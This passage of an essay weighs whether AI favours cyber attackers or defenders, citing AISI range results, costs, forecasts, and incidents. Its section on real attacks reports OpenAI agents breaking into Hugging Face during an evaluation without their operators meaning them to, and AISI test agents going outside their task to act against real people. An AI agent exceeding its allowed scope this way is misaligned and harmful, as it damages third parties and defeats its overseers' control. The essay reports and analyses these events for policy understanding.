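| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no human defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
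| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no human defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in April 2026, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The other models in the table are OpenAI's. AISI planted a route into the systems in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own.

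AISI repeatedly underestimated this progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends. But AISI had only six tasks that took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they couldn't measure how far its ability extended beyond them.

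Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cyber range that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Forecasters of AI progress had also underestimated models on other tests, but AISI had more relevant data than most of them.

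The five hours reported in headlines was the time of the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and used $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If these prices are typical, CNAS's worry about expensive models looks less pressing, because almost any criminal could afford a run. Access would be a bigger obstacle than money, because AISI had switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions.

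The test was still much easier than an attack on a well-run company. Zero Energy had automatic security software but nobody watching for intruders. A standard Windows protection was off, the latest security updates were missing, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on computer security, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

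Other features of the test probably understated the danger. No human helped the models, and AISI thinks better software around them or a bigger budget could have improved the results. Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

An attack can remain cheap even if defenders stop most attempts. At $168 per attempt, a successful attack would cost about $1,680 if a security team stopped nine attempts in ten. But each failure could warn the defenders and make later attempts less likely to work. The test couldn't measure this effect because it had no defenders to learn from the failures. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders because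 simpler tests are no longer hard enough for AI, though tests with defenders cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

The models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Lindsay argued that sabotage like Stuxnet is beyond most attackers because the skill is scarce, but research skill that costs $168 a run is no longer very scarce. However, Zero Energy contained office computers, so the test is weak evidence about sabotaging centrifuges or power stations.

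### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI also helps defenders find flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. They also found and patched previously unknown flaws, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). A month earlier, Google had reported that an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw, which the company believed was a first. AISI said that by May 2026 defenders were reporting significant advances in finding flaws with the newest models.

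The DARPA systems left unpatched about 20 percent of the planted flaws they found, better than the 30 percent in the illustration above. But the contest only measured whether a system could write a working fix. A hospital also has to test the fix and restart its computers, and an old machine may have no fix. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days and to take offline any systems they can't patch or monitor.

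AI can also add to the defenders' work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes convincing but false reports of flaws, which a language model can write in seconds and an expert may need hours or days to check. A team that can check ten reports a day keeps up if it receives ten real ones. If it also receives ninety false ones and can't tell which are real without checking, it will check only about one real report a day.

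The evidence most favorable to defenders comes from contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 such contests, in which defending agents patched 54.3 percent of the flaws and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep out every intruder and keep their services running. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a considerable advantage for either side. The stricter standard is also closer to what a real company needs, so the defenders' lead under the looser one is less reassuring than it looks.

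### How long the best models stay scarce

Defenders gain time if attackers can't get the best models. The National Academies think limits on access and exports could help, but only for a while, because similar models will spread, including open-weight ones, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Estimates from late 2025 put the general lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones at roughly three to eight months. The lag may differ on hacking tasks, since a model can do well on general tests and still lose track of the steps in a long attack.

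If open-weight models lagged eight months behind closed ones at hacking, they would be able to complete The Last Ones by about December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best open-weight model could handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed model could. That might be too little against Zero Energy but enough against a company that hasn't patched its systems in years. A restriction therefore mainly helps defenders who use the delay to fix their networks.

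Attackers may not need the best model. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an AI tool for testing network security, and criminals soon adopted it. The developer then stopped publishing the code, but researchers found about 1,500 copies running on the internet, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*.

### Attacks on real organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. Their operators hadn't meant them to. The breach is better evidence than success on a simulated network that AI can get past a real organization's defenses, but a single case doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

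AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of its cyber tests went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most evaluations around the beginning of October.

Deliberate attacks with AI also seem to be increasing. The NCSC reported a marked rise since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses with methods already available to ordinary criminals, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea of more of the same capability. It is hard to say how much of the increase is real, because better detection can also make attacks look more frequent, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points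 out.

In November 2026 a ten-day attack disrupted the European Commission's personnel and medical reimbursement systems. The EU's cybersecurity service said the attackers had used ARTEX. Staff still received their pay, and investigators were trying to find out whether the attackers had stolen any data.

Later that month, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down after an attack, though pensions and benefits continued to arrive. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack, but that other government statements were more cautious. Canada's government made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day as Burnham. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that neither government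 had published its evidence.

These attacks disrupted services, but the accounts available by early December included no reports of deaths or physical destruction. Officials seem to have inferred from the speed of the British attack that it used AI, but a skilled team with ordinary automation can work as fast. The incidents are therefore good evidence that government networks are still vulnerable, but weaker evidence of how much harm AI has added.

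### Biology and land war

Conclusions about hacking don't carry over to other kinds of attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that the same AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another.

In biology, AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Carrying out such a plan would still take materials, equipment and practical skill. Defense is also slower than in computing, because a company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally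 to understand viruses, defenders might not manage to cover every weakness.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main example was a land invasion across a front that can become too crowded to break through. In their illustration, the front has ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them. The largest force that can fight at one point counts as one unit. The defender spreads his troops evenly because he doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker fills as many points as he can. The table applies their formula to armies of equal size.

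| Size of each army (units) | Force that breaks through (units) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Cheap drones could increase the size of both forces in this sense. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that drone swarms might follow the pattern but that missile defense probably wouldn't. The slow-moving front in Ukraine fits the model, but drones are only one reason for it, so the war is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

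### Old errors and new tests

Each current forecast resembles an earlier one that failed or that nobody could score.

| Forecast | Earlier error it risks | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that solve ranges like Zero Energy will overwhelm real companies | Testing the Excalibur shell without skilled jamming; treating a break-in as paralysis | Cost of each successful attack on a network with an active security team |
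| AI will let defenders find and fix nearly every flaw | Trusting the Gaza barrier with too few soldiers behind it | Time from the discovery of a flaw until most users have installed the fix |
| Attackers will gain first and defenders later | Krepinevich's forecast without dates | Whether losses peak and then fall by a date stated in advance |
| The balance will hardly change | Expecting the quick victories of 1870 to repeat themselves in 1914 | Losses plus spending on security, as a share of the economy |

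Patch times are useful only alongside attack times. If attackers need 2 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company needs 20 days to patch it, the company is exposed for 18 days. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the exposure falls to 1.8 days, but if AI speeds up only the attackers, the exposure rises to 19.8 days. Speeding up both sides may still not help if AI also uncovers ten times as many flaws, because the company then has ten 1.8-day exposures in place of each 18-day one.

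Attack costs need the most care because laboratories usually report the price of computing, while a criminal also pays for access, failed attempts and turning a break-in into money. Losses are closer to what we want to know, but investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity online. That would help with models whose developers can see how customers use them, but not with open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers.

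In November 2026 the NCSC said that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The deadline makes this forecast easier to score than Panetta's warning, but a single minor attack would make it true. A government deciding how much to spend on defense would learn more from a forecast, with a stated probability, that British ransomware losses in 2028 will be at least double those of 2025 after inflation.
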